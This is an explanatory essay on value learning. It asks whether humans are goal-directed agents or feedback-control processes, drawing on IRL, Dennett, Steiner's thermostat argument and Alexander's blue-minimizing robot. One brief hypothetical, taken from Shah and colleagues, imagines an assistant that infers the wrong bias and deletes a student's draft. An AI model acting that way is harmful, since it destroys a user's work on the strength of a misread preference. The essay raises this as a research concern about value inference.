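# Whether humans are agents or control processes, and what that means for value learning

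## What is being asked, and the terms it uses

Value learning is the part of AI research that tries to get AI systems to infer what people want, so that nobody has to write it all down. Its methods usually assume that people are agents, meaning that they have goals and beliefs and act on both together. Some writers deny that a person has any single correct set of goals for a machine to find. Others think of people as collections of feedback loops, more like a thermostat than a chess player. If the usual assumption is wrong, what a system infers from watching people may be wrong too.

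Value learning becomes necessary when machine learning is applied to tasks beyond games. Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) point out in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* that an Atari game comes with a score, which a program can learn to raise. Ordering food or running a business has no such score. The objective exists only in the intentions of the person who sets the task, and that person may have only an implicit grasp of it. So the system has to learn the objective from the person's demonstrations, ratings, or choices between two attempts at the task.

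All of this data records behaviour rather than wants. Suppose an AI system runs the heating in a house, and its records show the resident turning the dial up at six every evening. Perhaps she likes a warm house and will pay for it, in which case the system should start heating at half past five. Or perhaps she comes in chilled from the street, turns the dial because she feels cold at that moment, and would have felt fine ten minutes later anyway. Heating the house early would then waste her money. The records are the same in both cases, so to tell them apart the system needs a model of how wants produce behaviour. Designers usually give it one that treats the person as an agent.

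### Agents, rewards and policies

Here, an agent is a system whose goals and beliefs explain its behaviour. For example, someone takes an umbrella because she wants to stay dry and thinks it will rain.

In the strict form of the idea, an agent has a utility function, a rule that gives each outcome a number, with higher numbers for preferred outcomes. The agent chooses the action with the highest expected utility, which is the average of those numbers weighted by how likely each outcome is. Suppose that staying dry with free hands is worth 10 to her, staying dry while carrying an umbrella 8, and getting soaked 0. If the chance of rain is 30%, leaving the umbrella at home is worth 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7, and taking it is worth 8, so she takes it. If the chance is 10%, leaving it is worth 9, so she leaves it. Her choice changes because her belief about the weather changes, while her utility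 function stays the same. Someone who sees only whether she takes the umbrella has to infer her belief and her utility function together.

Reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error which actions pay, spreads the same idea over time. In the textbook version, which Sutton and Barto set out in *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, the agent at each time step *t* receives a description of its situation, the state *S*ₜ, and selects an action *A*ₜ. One step later it receives a number, the reward *R*ₜ₊₁, and finds itself in a new state. It tries to make the total reward as large as it can on average. In the simplest case that total is

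*G*ₜ = *R*ₜ₊₁ + *R*ₜ₊₂ + … + *R*_T,

where *T* is the last step. The reward function is the rule that hands out these numbers. For a commuter it might subtract a point for every minute on the road and another for every coin she pays in tolls.

A policy is a rule that maps each situation to an action, or to a probability for each action. "Take the motorway unless the radio reports a jam" is a policy. A policy is enough to determine what somebody does, and the reward function is needed only to explain why. Two commuters could follow the motorway rule exactly, one because she hates sitting in traffic and the other because his boss hates lateness.

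Sutton and Barto state as a hypothesis that everything people mean by goals and purposes comes down to maximising expected total reward. They allow that the framework may not represent every problem usefully, and they set the reader an exercise on finding exceptions. They explain in a footnote that they write "agent" where engineers write "controller" because a wider audience understands it. A thermostat could also be called an agent in this sense, so their use of the word doesn't show whether people are agents rather than control processes.

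Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) reverses this procedure by starting from observed behaviour and looking for a reward function that would explain it, given an assumption about how reward produces behaviour. If the commuter takes the slow road every day although a toll motorway runs beside it, an IRL program may infer that she would rather lose the time than pay the toll. That inference holds only if she knows about the motorway and mostly chooses what suits her. Under a different assumption, the program would infer something different from the same trips.

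Value learning is the wider term, because a system can also learn from ratings or from what people tell it. Leike and colleagues propose training one model on a user's feedback until it captures what the user intends, then training a policy to score well by that model. They describe this as separating what to achieve from how to achieve it.

### The intentional stance

All of these methods interpret behaviour as directed at goals, which the philosopher Daniel Dennett calls taking the intentional stance. *True Believers* (Dennett, 1981) compares this stance with two other ways of predicting what a thing will do. From the physical stance, one works out the thing's physical make-up and applies the laws of physics. From the design stance, one ignores the make-up and assumes that the thing will do what it was designed to do. Almost anyone can predict when an alarm clock will ring without knowing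 whether it runs on a spring or a battery, but predicting what a clock full of liquid helium will do requires the physical stance.

The third way is the intentional stance, in which one treats the thing as a rational agent. One works out what it ought to believe and want, given its place in the world, and predicts that it will act on those beliefs to get what it wants. In Dennett's example, Mrs Gardner tells her husband on the telephone that she hears he is bringing the boss to dinner, and asks him to pick up some wine. A listener can predict that within the hour a car will stop on the drive and two people will get out, one of them with a bottle. A being that knew only physics would have to calculate what happens at every junction on the route to reach the same prediction.

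In Dennett's *Precis of the intentional stance* (1988), an "intentional system" is anything that one can predict in this way, "whatever its innards". The definition is broad, but Dennett excludes lecterns, because saying that a lectern wants to stay where it is and believes that it is already there adds nothing to what everybody knew about lecterns. He also denies that the stance is merely subjective. Anyone is free to adopt it or not, but whether it then predicts well is a matter of fact.

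### What a thermostat does

The blog series Slime Mold Time Mold's *The Mind in the Wheel* takes a thermostat apart using temperatures in degrees Fahrenheit. The parts are few:

- The **sensor** measures the temperature of the house and reports 68.
- The **set point** is the target, which the owner has put at 72.
- The **comparator** subtracts one from the other.
- The **error signal** is the result, here 72 − 68 = 4 degrees. (The series subtracts the other way round and gets −4. The sign is a convention.)
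- The **heater** runs while there is an error to remove.

As the house warms, the reading rises and the error shrinks until it reaches zero and the heater stops. If somebody opens a door or heat leaks out through the windows, the reading falls again. Engineers call such outside influences disturbances. The path from the sensor to the heater, through the air of the house and back to the sensor, is a feedback loop. A control system is a feedback loop that acts to keep a sensed quantity near a target. "Control" here means feedback control, not the control of AI systems.

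The hardware limits what the loop can do. A furnace with three settings can use low heat for a small error and full heat for a large one, while an on-off furnace has only one level of heat. Without air conditioning, the thermostat cannot cool a house that is at 80 degrees. Many older thermostats sense temperature with a coil of brass and steel that changes shape as it warms. If someone ties a string around the coil so that it always reads 60, the furnace will run until something breaks, however hot the house gets. The loop holds the reading at the set point, so it keeps the house there only while the reading tracks the house's temperature.

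A simple thermostat compares one number with another. It doesn't list options, predict their results or rank those results. Sutton, Barto and Williams draw much the same distinction between two classes of control problem in *Reinforcement Learning is Direct Adaptive Optimal Control*. Regulation and tracking problems involve following a reference, while optimal control problems involve maximising or minimising some measure of the system's behaviour and may have no reference.

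Suppose electricity is cheap until five o'clock and expensive afterwards. The thermostat heats whenever its reading drops below 72, regardless of the price. A system that searches for the best action would predict the temperatures and the bill under different heating schedules, score the schedules and run the best one. It might well start the furnace at four, even though the house is already at the target temperature. To do this, it needs a model of the house and the electricity prices, which the thermostat doesn't need. The thermostat also corrects for an open window that no model predicted.

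The line between agents and control processes is not always sharp. Slime Mold Time Mold note that a more elaborate thermostat could use weather reports to heat the house before a cold snap arrives. A system can also combine the two designs in layers. Sutton and Barto describe a bioreactor, a vat in which bacteria make useful chemicals, where a learning agent sets target temperatures and stirring rates, and ordinary control systems work the heating elements and motors to reach them. The whole plant contains both an agent and control loops, so asking which of the two it is would be a poor question.

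Someone who knows how a thermostat is wired can still take the intentional stance toward it. The philosopher Jonathan Bennett writes in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* that, on this stance, a thermostat that closed its switch at noon perceived that the temperature was below 65 degrees, wanted it to be 65, and thought that closing the switch was the way to raise it. The perception, the want and the thought each correspond to something in the wiring.

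Dennett himself calls the thermostat about as degenerate a case as could hold anyone's attention. The same mechanism, connected to other parts, could regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train, so it is a stretch to credit it with beliefs about heat. If it had more senses and more ways to act, it would be harder to put to any other use, and on his account describing it as having beliefs would be more justified.

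### Steiner's post and three separate questions

On 15 March 2019 Charlie Steiner published "Humans aren't agents - what then for value learning?" on LessWrong, an online forum that hosted much of the early discussion of AI alignment. Steiner has a doctorate in condensed matter physics and writes independently about value learning.

The post came out of a failure that Steiner (2019) had described seventeen days earlier in *How to get value learning and reference wrong*. He had spent six months working on a design in which an AI system first learns to predict the world, then learns from labelled examples which states of the world are good, and finally acts to bring those about. He came to think that the system would first have to model the people who supply the examples, and on their own terms. But his models of people were too fine-grained to contain any basic object that was "the values".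 He reports having since found a better way to understand humans, the intentional stance. In a later post, *The AI is the model*, he says he had initially hoped for something like a utility function, purely about preferences, that could be plugged into an AI system that did its planning separately.

The March post compares a person to a thermostat whose apparent goal changes when the vents upstairs are blocked, and concludes that telling a computer to assume that humans are agents will not work. The comparison is about how an observer interprets behaviour, and Steiner does not claim that brains contain comparators and set points. Slime Mold Time Mold also use a thermostat, but they hold that thirst, hunger, fear and shame are error signals in control systems that drive behaviour. A reader could accept either claim and reject the other.

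The slogan "humans aren't agents" runs together three questions.

*Does a person have one correct set of wants?* The question is whether all the facts about someone, including every neuron, would single out one list of wants as correct. Steiner says they would not. Dennett gives a similar answer for hard cases such as self-deception, where he thinks there may be no fact about exactly what the person believes or desires. He also thinks we can ignore in practice the possibility that radically different readings of a whole person would predict equally well.

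Whether the mind consists of control systems is a question for physiology and psychology, and experiments can help answer it. A yes would not settle whether people have one correct set of wants. If set points count as wants, a brain made only of control loops might have a definite set of them.

*Which model should an AI system use to learn from people?* This is an engineering question, and the answer can depend on the task. A designer who doubts that people have one true utility function may still use the agent model because it predicts well enough for the purpose. Leike and colleagues assume only that a system can learn a user's intentions "to a sufficiently high accuracy". That assumption does not obviously require a unique list of wants, but it does require a standard of accuracy, which somebody has to choose if Steiner is right.

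In the house with the heating dial, two models of the resident might both correctly predict for months that she will turn the dial at six. One treats her as an agent who trades comfort against money, and the other as a loop with a set point of 70 degrees. Then the price of electricity triples. The agent model predicts that she will put up with a cooler house if the money matters enough to her, while the simple loop model predicts that she will turn the dial just as before.

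## The view that people are agents whose goals can be inferred

The agent model applies to the tripled electricity price because it separates what the resident wants from her circumstances. If her past choices reveal how much warmth she would give up to save a pound, a system can work out what she would want at prices she has never paid, which it could not do from a list of her habits. This is the view's main attraction for value learning, since an assistant is most useful in situations where nobody has shown it what to do.

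### What the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem proves

Summing up a person's wants as a set of numbers may seem arbitrary. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in 1947 that it loses nothing if her preferences meet four conditions. The conditions concern preferences between gambles. abramdemski, in *VNM Theorem*, a reference page on LessWrong, builds these up from outcomes: an outcome counts as a gamble, and so does any finite set of gambles with a probability attached to each. The four conditions, or axioms, are these:

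- Completeness: of any two gambles, she prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if she prefers tea to coffee and coffee to water, she prefers tea to water.
- Continuity: if she ranks the drinks in that order, there is some chance of tea, with water otherwise, that she likes exactly as much as coffee for certain.
- Independence: if she prefers tea to coffee, she also prefers a coin toss between tea and cake to a coin toss between coffee and cake.

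By the theorem, her preferences meet these conditions if and only if there is a utility function for which she always prefers the gamble with the higher expected utility.

Continuity gives a way to measure utility. For the woman with the umbrella, staying dry with free hands was worth 10, staying dry with an umbrella 8, and getting soaked 0. The 8 means that she is indifferent between carrying the umbrella and taking an 80% chance of the best outcome with a 20% chance of the worst. Independence then lets us replace every outcome in a complicated gamble with its equivalent mixture of best and worst. This reduces each gamble to a single chance of the best outcome, and she prefers the gamble with the higher chance. The scale is arbitrary. Utilities of 50, 42 and 10 would describe the same preferences, so the theorem gives no way to compare the strength of her wants with someone else's.

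According to a well-known argument, a sensible person should obey at least the second axiom. Someone who prefers tea to coffee, coffee to water and water to tea would pay a penny for each swap and end up with the drink she started with, three pence poorer. But this argument is about how people should choose. As the encyclopedia article *Decision Theory* explains, defenders of expected utility lay down axioms, argue that rationality requires them, and then prove that preferences obeying them can be represented numerically. The theorem is only the last of these steps, and it doesn't show that real people obey the axioms, which is a question for experiments.

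The theorem also doesn't claim that a person who obeys its axioms has a utility function in her head. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory* make this point about a related theorem by Leonard Savage, which derives a person's probabilities as well as her utilities from her preferences. The derived numbers may have little to do with her actual beliefs and desires, and another formula might match her psychology better. Still, the notes add that the best explanation of such orderly preferences would seem to be that she does have those beliefs and desires. This inference is reasonable, but the theorem doesn't prove it.

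*Decision Theory* treats preferences as judgements about which actions would bring about better outcomes, and people don't always act on their judgements. A system that sees only what people do therefore needs a further assumption about how often they choose what they prefer.

### Inferring wants from imperfect choices

If a program assumed that people always choose what they like best, a single apple in a month of crisps would refute its theory that she prefers crisps. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, describe the usual way round this. Most IRL methods assume either that the person is optimal or that she is Boltzmann rational, meaning that she takes better actions more often. In the Boltzmann case, the probability of an option is

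P(option) = exp(β × utility of the option) / sum of exp(β × utility) over all the options.

β (beta) measures how reliably she picks the better option. At β = 0 she chooses at random, and as β grows she comes closer to always choosing the better option.

Suppose β = 1, an apple is worth 1 to her and crisps are worth 2. Then exp(1) is about 2.72 and exp(2) about 7.39, so she picks crisps with probability 7.39 / (2.72 + 7.39), or 73%. Value learning works in the other direction, inferring her values from her choices. Suppose a program starts by giving equal probability to two hypotheses, that she values crisps one point above an apple and that she values an apple one point above crisps. After she takes crisps once, the program gives the first hypothesis a probability of 73%. After she takes crisps three times in a row, the probability is 95%. If she then takes an apple, it falls only to 88%,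 because the earlier choices still count as evidence.

The 73% has more than one explanation, however. If β is 2 and the gap between crisps and apple is only 0.5, the formula gives the same figure, because it depends only on the product of the two. A designer can settle this by setting β to 1 and measuring every gap in those units, which works as long as the person choosing stays equally reliable. Suppose she is tired in the evening and her β falls to 0.5, but her tastes don't change. She will now pick crisps 62% of the time, and a program that still assumes β = 1 will infer that her preference for crisps over apples is only half as strong as it was at lunch.

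For decisions that unfold over time, the formula uses the total reward that an action leads to instead of the immediate reward. Shah and colleagues write this total as

*Q*(*s*, *a*) = *r*(*s*, *a*) + γ Σ *T*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) max *Q*(*s*′, *a*′).

The value of taking action *a* in state *s* is the immediate reward *r* plus the value of acting as well as possible afterwards. The sum averages over the states *s*′ that might come next, using their probabilities *T*, and γ (gamma) reduces the weight of later rewards. Because this value includes later rewards, a program can infer that somebody standing in a dull queue wants the concert at the end of it. The model also assumes that she has correct beliefs about what her actions lead to.

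The Boltzmann formula is also used outside IRL. With two options, it is the Bradley–Terry model of paired comparisons, which language model developers adopted in the early 2020s to turn people's choices between two answers into a reward for training.

### Adding known biases

Biases, unlike random mistakes, push in one direction, so they don't average out over many observations. Shah and colleagues give the example of a graduate student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. A model that allows only for random mistakes gives no basis for inferring that she underestimated the work and wanted to finish earlier, rather than that she overestimated it and wanted to finish even later. Including people's tendency to underestimate how long things take makes it possible to infer that she wanted to meet the deadline.

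Owain Evans, Andreas Stuhlmüller and Noah Goodman built IRL methods of this kind for short-sightedness and for hyperbolic discounting, in which the value people place on a reward falls steeply over the first days of delay and more gently after that. Many people prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, but once the 30 days have passed, some of them prefer $100 now to $110 tomorrow. Dividing each sum by 1 + 0.2 × (days of delay) reproduces this switch. Thirty days ahead, the $100 is worth 14.3 and the $110 is worth 15.3, but on the day itself they are worth 100 and 91.7. An agent who discounted rewards by the same percentage for each day of delay would never switch, because the two payments are always one day apart.

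A person may also know that she gives in to temptation, and this changes what can be inferred from her behaviour. In the small grid worlds that Shah and colleagues use, a "naive" simulated agent heads for a large reward, passes a smaller one on the way and gives in to it. A "sophisticated" agent foresees the temptation and takes a longer and more dangerous route to avoid it. Someone who walks three streets out of her way to avoid a bakery may love cake, but a program without a model of temptation could easily conclude that she dislikes what the bakery sells.

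Assuming the wrong bias can be worse than assuming none. If the program explains the student's late nights by hyperbolic discounting, it may infer that she enjoys writing through the night. Shah and colleagues imagine an assistant that deletes her draft so that she can enjoy writing it again. They therefore tried training a neural network to learn how simulated people plan, instead of choosing a bias in advance. Because an unrestricted theory of someone's biases can make any reward function fit their behaviour, they first trained the network on tasks with known rewards in one version, and assumed that the person was close to optimal in another. Learning the bias helped compared with assuming a wrong one, but the network's planning was so imprecise that the errors outweighed the gain. They concluded in 2019 that systems would need both data and built-in knowledge of human biases for the foreseeable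 future.

All of this still assumes that people are agents with goals, because calling something a bias means saying that it leads a person away from what she wants.

### Whether the pattern is real

These methods split behaviour into a part that goals explain and a remainder that counts as noise or bias. Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, offers a test, applicable to any data, of whether such a split reflects a real pattern or only the observer's choice. His example is a picture of 900 dots that form five black bars on a white background, with some dots flipped at random. Listing the colour of every dot takes 900 bits. One can instead send the rule, which alternates ten black dots with ten white, and a list of exceptions. Naming one dot out of 900 takes about ten bits, so nine exceptions take about ninety, and the whole message is far shorter than the full list. Dennett defines a pattern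 as real if some such shorter description exists, whether or not anybody has found it. If enough dots are flipped, the rule and its exceptions take as many bits as the full list, and the pattern no longer exists.

People who take the intentional stance compress human behaviour in this way and accept some errors in exchange, as in the prediction about Mrs Gardner's husband and the wine. Dennett uses the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to one rule about their neighbours, to show how much calculation this can save. In principle, one can build a chess-playing computer out of these cells. An observer who knew only the rule would have to calculate a few trillion cells over a few hundred thousand steps to predict what happens next, but one who realised that the cells were playing chess could just look for White's best move.

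The pattern is real even for observers who could predict people's behavior from physics alone. Dennett had earlier imagined Martians who can predict every movement of a stockbroker's fingers as he telephones an order for 500 shares in General Motors. Countless other movements would have placed the same order and affected the market in the same way. If the Martians don't see this, they have missed something true about the world. The philosopher Jerry Fodor thought that such a pattern must come from brain structures that explicitly represent each belief. Dennett disagrees, because many small processes could together produce the same pattern. If he is right, discovering that brains consist of feedback loops would not by itself refute the agent model.

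The stance relies on assumptions about what people want as well as on their behaviour. Dennett's basic rule is to credit a person with the desires she ought to have, such as survival, food, comfort and freedom from pain, and to demand a special explanation for anything bizarre. An AI system would need similar starting assumptions. It also could not simply take people at their word because, as Dennett points out, language forces people to be more specific than their wants are. He imagines a waiter who asks a customer exactly how many baked beans he would like.

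The same data can contain more than one real pattern. In Dennett's *Real Patterns*, two observers, Jones and Brown, interpret the same woman, Ella, and bet on what she will do. Both do much better than chance and treat their mistakes as noise, yet they can disagree even about whether she will kill herself. If she does, Dennett says, this need not show that Brown, who predicted it, had the better interpretation overall, since Jones may have been right on other occasions when Brown was wrong. Ten years earlier, Dennett had called radically different interpretations practically negligible for human beings, but here he calls them a genuine and stable possibility. His argument therefore strongly supports using the agent model for prediction, but gives weaker support to the idea that the model will find one set of wants.

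### Being wrong about one's own values

People talk as though they have values to discover. Someone trains as a lawyer for years, then decides that she was following her parents' plan and never wanted to be one. *We Don't Know Our Own Values, but Reward Bridges The Is-Ought Gap*, by the alignment researchers John Wentworth and David Lorell (2024), takes remarks like this at face value. On this reading, she had a belief about her own values and now thinks it was false; she hasn't just swapped one urge for another. Wentworth and Lorell infer that people have something like a mental map of their values, which they revise as evidence comes in. What people say they want, choose or enjoy at the moment can be evidence of their values, but Wentworth and Lorell don't equate any of these with values.

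People don't seem able to learn what to want from facts about the world, so it is puzzling where evidence about their values could come from. Wentworth and Lorell propose that people treat their brain's reward signals as this evidence. In their example, a man eats escamoles for the first time, enjoys them and concludes that they are good. Then he learns that they are ant larvae, feels disgusted and lowers his opinion. Later he reflects that he would feel disgust at any insect in his mouth, whatever he valued. He raises his opinion again because the disgust is only weak evidence about his values, just as wet grass is weaker evidence of rain once one knows that the sprinkler was on.

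If this is right, a person's choices show her current best guess about her values, and a system that fits a utility function to those choices will learn her mistakes as well. Reading the reward signals directly wouldn't solve the problem either, because they are only evidence about her values. *Locating Values in the Space of Possibilities* (Aronowitz, 2024) also argues that neither the reward of outcomes nor the expected value of actions is all that a person values.

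People can reason as though they had real values without having them, just as someone can have detailed beliefs about where a dog is when there is no dog. In a follow-up post that addresses this problem, *Values Are Real Like Harry Potter*, Wentworth and Lorell imagine a television showing a computer-generated object that exists nowhere else. A viewer can still notice a scratch on it and predict that the scratch will be there later. The object is "a thing" to the extent that treating the images as views of a single object compresses them. Similarly, they say, a person's values are a thing to the extent that one consistent valuation compresses her reward signals. This is close to Dennett's test, with reward signals in place of behaviour. They accept that the claim is empirical and that the sceptic would be right if the signals turned out not to compress well.

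The test also separates a change in values from a change in beliefs about them. If having a child alters someone's reward signals for years, two valuations will describe her life better than one, so her values have changed. If she finds that she feels squeamish about trampling on colleagues to gain power, and realises that she always would have, she has only learned about her values. One commenter raised the harder case of rats that dislike salt until they run short of it. Their values may have changed, or they may have valued a stable salt level in the body all along. The reply was to prefer whichever description compresses the rewards better.

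Drugs are a harder case. Wentworth and Lorell say that someone who feels a drug rush will usually conclude that the drug is interfering with her reward signals, as a viewer blames the television when half the screen turns blue. Another objection in the comments was that some people say they like the drug. Two people could know every reward signal a drug user has ever received and still disagree about whether she values the drug. One could defend the idea of values here by comparing them to temperature, which is useful in physics even though the speeds of all the particles in a gas don't fix it exactly, but the uncertainty that remains about a gas is tiny.

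## Steiner's argument that a person's wants have no single correct description

In Steiner's view, each side of the disagreement about the drug user has a model of her that works in some situations, and no further fact about her makes one model's list of wants the correct one. He therefore would not expect more data to end the disagreement. He supports this view with the example of a thermostat, which works too simply for anyone to suspect that it has hidden wants.

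### From blocked vents to heroin

Steiner's example is an on-off thermostat with a single sensor. Someone who watches it in an ordinary house could predict its behavior well by assuming that it wants the house to be at 70 degrees.

Then somebody blocks the vents that carry warm air upstairs. The bedrooms go cold, and the thermostat does nothing about the vents. It now behaves as though it only ever wanted the ground floor at 70 degrees. Its inability to unblock the vents doesn't settle what it wants, since a paralysed man can still want a window shut. But the thermostat could send some heat upstairs by running the furnace for longer, and it still switches the furnace off as soon as the sensor downstairs reads 70.

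Steiner thinks that once one knows how a thermostat is wired, it is a mistake to ask whether it wanted the whole house warm or only the ground floor. Both wants belong to models that an observer uses to think about the thermostat, and people tend to mistake features of their models for features of things.

The observer can keep repairing the model. The claim that the thermostat wants the ground floor at 70 works whether the vents are open or blocked. It fails if there is a candle next to the sensor, because the sensor stays warm while the room cools, so perhaps the thermostat wants the air around the sensor at 70. In Steiner's final version, the thermostat wants to raise its output signal whenever the input voltage is below the voltage set by the dial. This is correct in almost any house, but it describes a circuit, and one might as well drop the word "wants" and use physics. Each repair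 makes the model accurate in more environments, but also more concrete and less like a model of an agent.

Steiner then applies this to himself. In the environment where humans evolved, he would behave like someone who wants fresh fruit and vegetables. If Doritos are available, he eats those instead. An observer can cover both cases by saying that he wants food that tastes good. If someone pumps heroin into his brain, he will behave like someone who wants more heroin. The observer has to use anatomy and chemistry, rather than his tastes, to predict that.

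Steiner thinks the fruit model failed because the environment changed in a way the model didn't cover, as happened with the vents. He rejects the alternative explanation that the person wanted tasty food all along and fruit was just the tastiest thing around. That reasoning has no obvious place to stop. If tasty food is the true want because that description still fits once Doritos arrive, then the true want should be some chemical event in the brain, because that description still fits once heroin arrives too. Hardly anyone would accept that as an account of what a person values.

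The comparison with the thermostat is weaker in one respect, because a model of a person that covers more environments is sometimes *more* like a model of an agent. For example, only the agent model of the resident could allow for the tripled electricity price. Crediting someone with more beliefs and goals also makes it easier to predict that she will give up Doritos after a doctor warns her about her blood pressure. And unlike a thermostat, people check the vents when their bedrooms are cold.

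Steiner's conclusion can hold without a gradual progression from descriptions of wants to descriptions of physics, however. It requires only that several levels of description each work over some range, and that nothing about the person makes one of them the level at which her values are found. The heroin case supports this, because a model built from goals and beliefs has to treat the craving as a new goal with no explanation.

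### What the conclusion denies and what it leaves standing

Steiner claims that no level of idealisation, meaning how much detail a model of the person leaves out, is the one true level for finding a person's true values. In *The AI is the model* he splits this into two claims, that the atoms that make up a human being have no single true utility function, and that no single level of abstraction is the right one for finding wants in them.

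The level at which a person is described affects what their wants are about. Steiner gives the example of wanting to go to the gym. This want doesn't refer to any particular arrangement of atoms, and a purely chemical description of him would include no gym for him to want to go to. An AI system that predicts the world in terms of atoms would need a concept of Steiner as someone who wants things, and compatible concepts of "going" and "gym". He compares this to the biologist Jakob von Uexküll's idea of an *umwelt*, the world as a particular animal models it. A tick's world consists mostly of things to climb and warm mammals, which it recognises by smell and temperature.

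Steiner accepts that people want things. "Charlie wants to go to the gym" is true in the ordinary sense, and it helps Charlie's friends predict where he will be. Steiner also thinks some descriptions of wants are better than others, since everyday use rules out many of them, though it leaves more than one. In a comment under the March post, he says that if God had ordained some true values, God could have put them at any level, including chemistry. But we can be confident that a simple chemical description won't give us a good generalisation of how people use the phrase "our values" in everyday life.

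Dennett's test for real patterns doesn't pick out a single correct description either, because which pattern compresses the data best depends on what data one has. Records of what people ate ten thousand years ago might favour "wants fruit and vegetables", while adding a year of supermarket receipts would favour "wants tasty food". Using all the available data, as a defender of the agent model could sensibly propose, would still leave out situations that haven't happened yet, where a value learner most needs information about what people want.

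Steiner rejects the instruction to assume that humans are agents, because many interpretations of a person satisfy that instruction. He suggests that an AI system might instead have to learn from people how they model each other.

### The blue-minimizing robot

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, had made a similar argument eight years earlier in *The Blue-Minimizing Robot* (Alexander, 2011). His robot rolls along, scanning the scene with its camera and firing a laser wherever the blue in the picture passes a threshold. Anyone watching would say that its goal is to rid the world of blue things. Perhaps it is a surgical robot that destroys cancer cells marked with blue dye.

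Alexander then puts the robot in a room with a grey projector that casts a hologram of a blue object. The robot shoots the hologram to no effect and ignores the projector, which it would have to destroy to get rid of the blue. If someone puts a colour-inverting lens over its camera, the robot doesn't resist or correct for the change, and starts shooting yellow things.

Alexander also imagines that the robot has a human-level intelligence in a side module, which cannot read the robot's program and learns about itself only by watching what the robot does. It might conclude that it is on a quest against blue, and feel ashamed when it finds itself shooting yellow objects. Friends might tell it that it secretly wants status, or that one agent inside it hates blue and another hates yellow. Alexander thinks such explanations are partly true, but that the basic mistake was to call the robot a blue-minimizer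 at all. One could write a utility function with exceptions for holograms and lenses, but he compares this to overfitting, or adding terms to a curve until it passes through every data point. The robot's builders wanted to remove blue, but the robot only executes a program, so he calls it a "behavior-executor".

This goes further than Steiner, who accepts that a thermostat wants something as long as the description is useful. One commenter objected that pointing at the robot's program doesn't show that it has no goal, any more than pointing at its atoms would, just as explaining rainbows doesn't show that they don't exist. Alexander replied that a goal, as he uses the word, has to remain a goal when the context changes. A robot that really aimed to kill terrorists would fight off a hacker who tried to reprogram it to build cars, but his robot lets anybody put a lens on it.

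Later in the same series, Alexander used this kind of stability to separate preferences from urges. Suppose a dieter feels tempted by a cookie on the table. If the table were empty but he had a button that would teleport a cookie from the shop into his stomach, he would feel no urge to press it. He would happily press a button that removed the temptation. By contrast, a boy who wants to be an astronaut would press a button that made him an astronaut and refuse to press a button that removed his ambition.

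By this test, the heroin user in Steiner's example may have an urge rather than a preference, since many addicts would be glad to lose the craving. The test gives a reason to take some of a person's apparent wants more seriously than others, which the thermostat comparison does not. But it can classify the same desire differently at different times. One commenter noted that his desire to browse a favourite website is an unwelcome temptation before a job interview but acceptable afterwards. Alexander also points out that people's considered preferences often have little influence on what they do. Someone may believe that helping others matters most and still give far less than half her income to charity.

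### Whether reflection reveals what people want

Unlike a person, the robot doesn't predict what its actions will lead to. Wei Dai, a regular contributor to LessWrong, argued that adding this ability would do little to settle what the robot wants. He imagined a robot that represents the world as a flat grid of coloured cells, predicts that any blue cell it shoots will change colour, and has a utility function that counts blue cells as bad. It behaves just like the original. Even though this robot's utility function is written explicitly in its code, it doesn't settle what the robot wants in the real world, because the function applies only to the robot's model and the real world isn't a grid of coloured cells.

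Another commenter, steven0461, answered that the robot doesn't care what it actually wants, but people do, because they have additional structure that the robot lacks. He argued that we can consult that structure instead of just watching what people do on autopilot. If asked what he would want after a radical change in how he understood the world, he would say that he had some guesses and would like to defer to a smarter version of himself. His ordinary behaviour might fit some utility function quite well, but he saw no reason to follow that function if he decided on reflection that he didn't want to. Wei Dai summed this up by saying that our "actual values" come from our being philosophers rather than consequentialists (beings who choose actions for their results).

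Other commenters raised two problems. One was that people differ more in their philosophical intuitions than in their basic desires, so this view would give them very diverse values. The other was that a robot could also ask to defer to a wiser version of itself, in much the same words, and then go straight back to shooting blue things. It isn't clear why an observer should trust what this robot says over what it does, since its answer is also behaviour that needs interpreting.

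In 2019 a commenter put steven0461's answer to Steiner, objecting that the thermostat analogy leaves out the part of a person that actually wants something. Steiner mostly agreed. He added that introspection is better at producing talk than at producing a utility function over states of the world, and that no separate organ does the introspecting. Dividing a mind into a part that reflects and a part that doesn't is itself an abstraction, he argued, and there is more than one place to draw the line. The commenter replied that learning from what people say about hypothetical cases seems no harder than learning from what they do. Steiner hoped so, but thought that a system would need to model speech and other behaviour together.

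Unlike a thermostat, a person can reflect on what she wants, and her reflection provides evidence about her wants. That evidence doesn't establish a single correct description of them, because she might give one answer when tired and another when rested, or change her mind depending on which argument she hears first. Somebody has to decide which of her answers count.

In *The blue minimising robot and model splintering* (2021), the alignment researcher Stuart Armstrong considers building something like this additional structure into the robot. He says that if the robot had learned its behaviour from rewards for shooting blue objects, it would look like a badly designed blue-minimizer after all. Its makers could have it improve its own reward function as it learns more about the world, instead of trying to get the design right at the start. He does not expect reinforcement learning to produce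 this ability by itself, but thinks it may be possible to design it in, since people manage it imperfectly. The robot would still need some standard for what counts as an improvement. Once it learns about holograms, its reward function could come to target blue paint, blue light, or whatever its makers wanted to destroy, and its past rewards may fit all three.

### Taylor's objections

Jessica Taylor, another alignment researcher, argued in the comments that Steiner's position was hard to hold consistently. She wrote that anyone who builds an AI system wants something from it and is therefore an agent with respect to that thing. A person who wanted nothing would have no reason to build one or to refrain from building one. She imagined someone saying that it would be bad to build an AI that assumes people want things. When asked what "bad" means, this person says it means not leading to what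 the people involved want, but then can't explain what "want" means.

Steiner answered by distinguishing wanting from capitalized "Wanting". He wants things in the ordinary sense, meaning that a useful class of models describes him as wanting them. He denies that he Wants things, because that would require one privileged function from a person's physical state to the things she wants. When he calls a design bad, he is relying on his current model of himself. He says an AI system could try to find that self-model and treat it as what he Really Wants, but he uses several models of himself, all of them vague and fallible.

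Taylor's argument works against someone who thinks that people want nothing, but Steiner doesn't think that. After Steiner's reply, Taylor rightly conceded that nobody can directly infer a "platonic Want" from a person's physical state, at least without a lot more psychology and philosophy.

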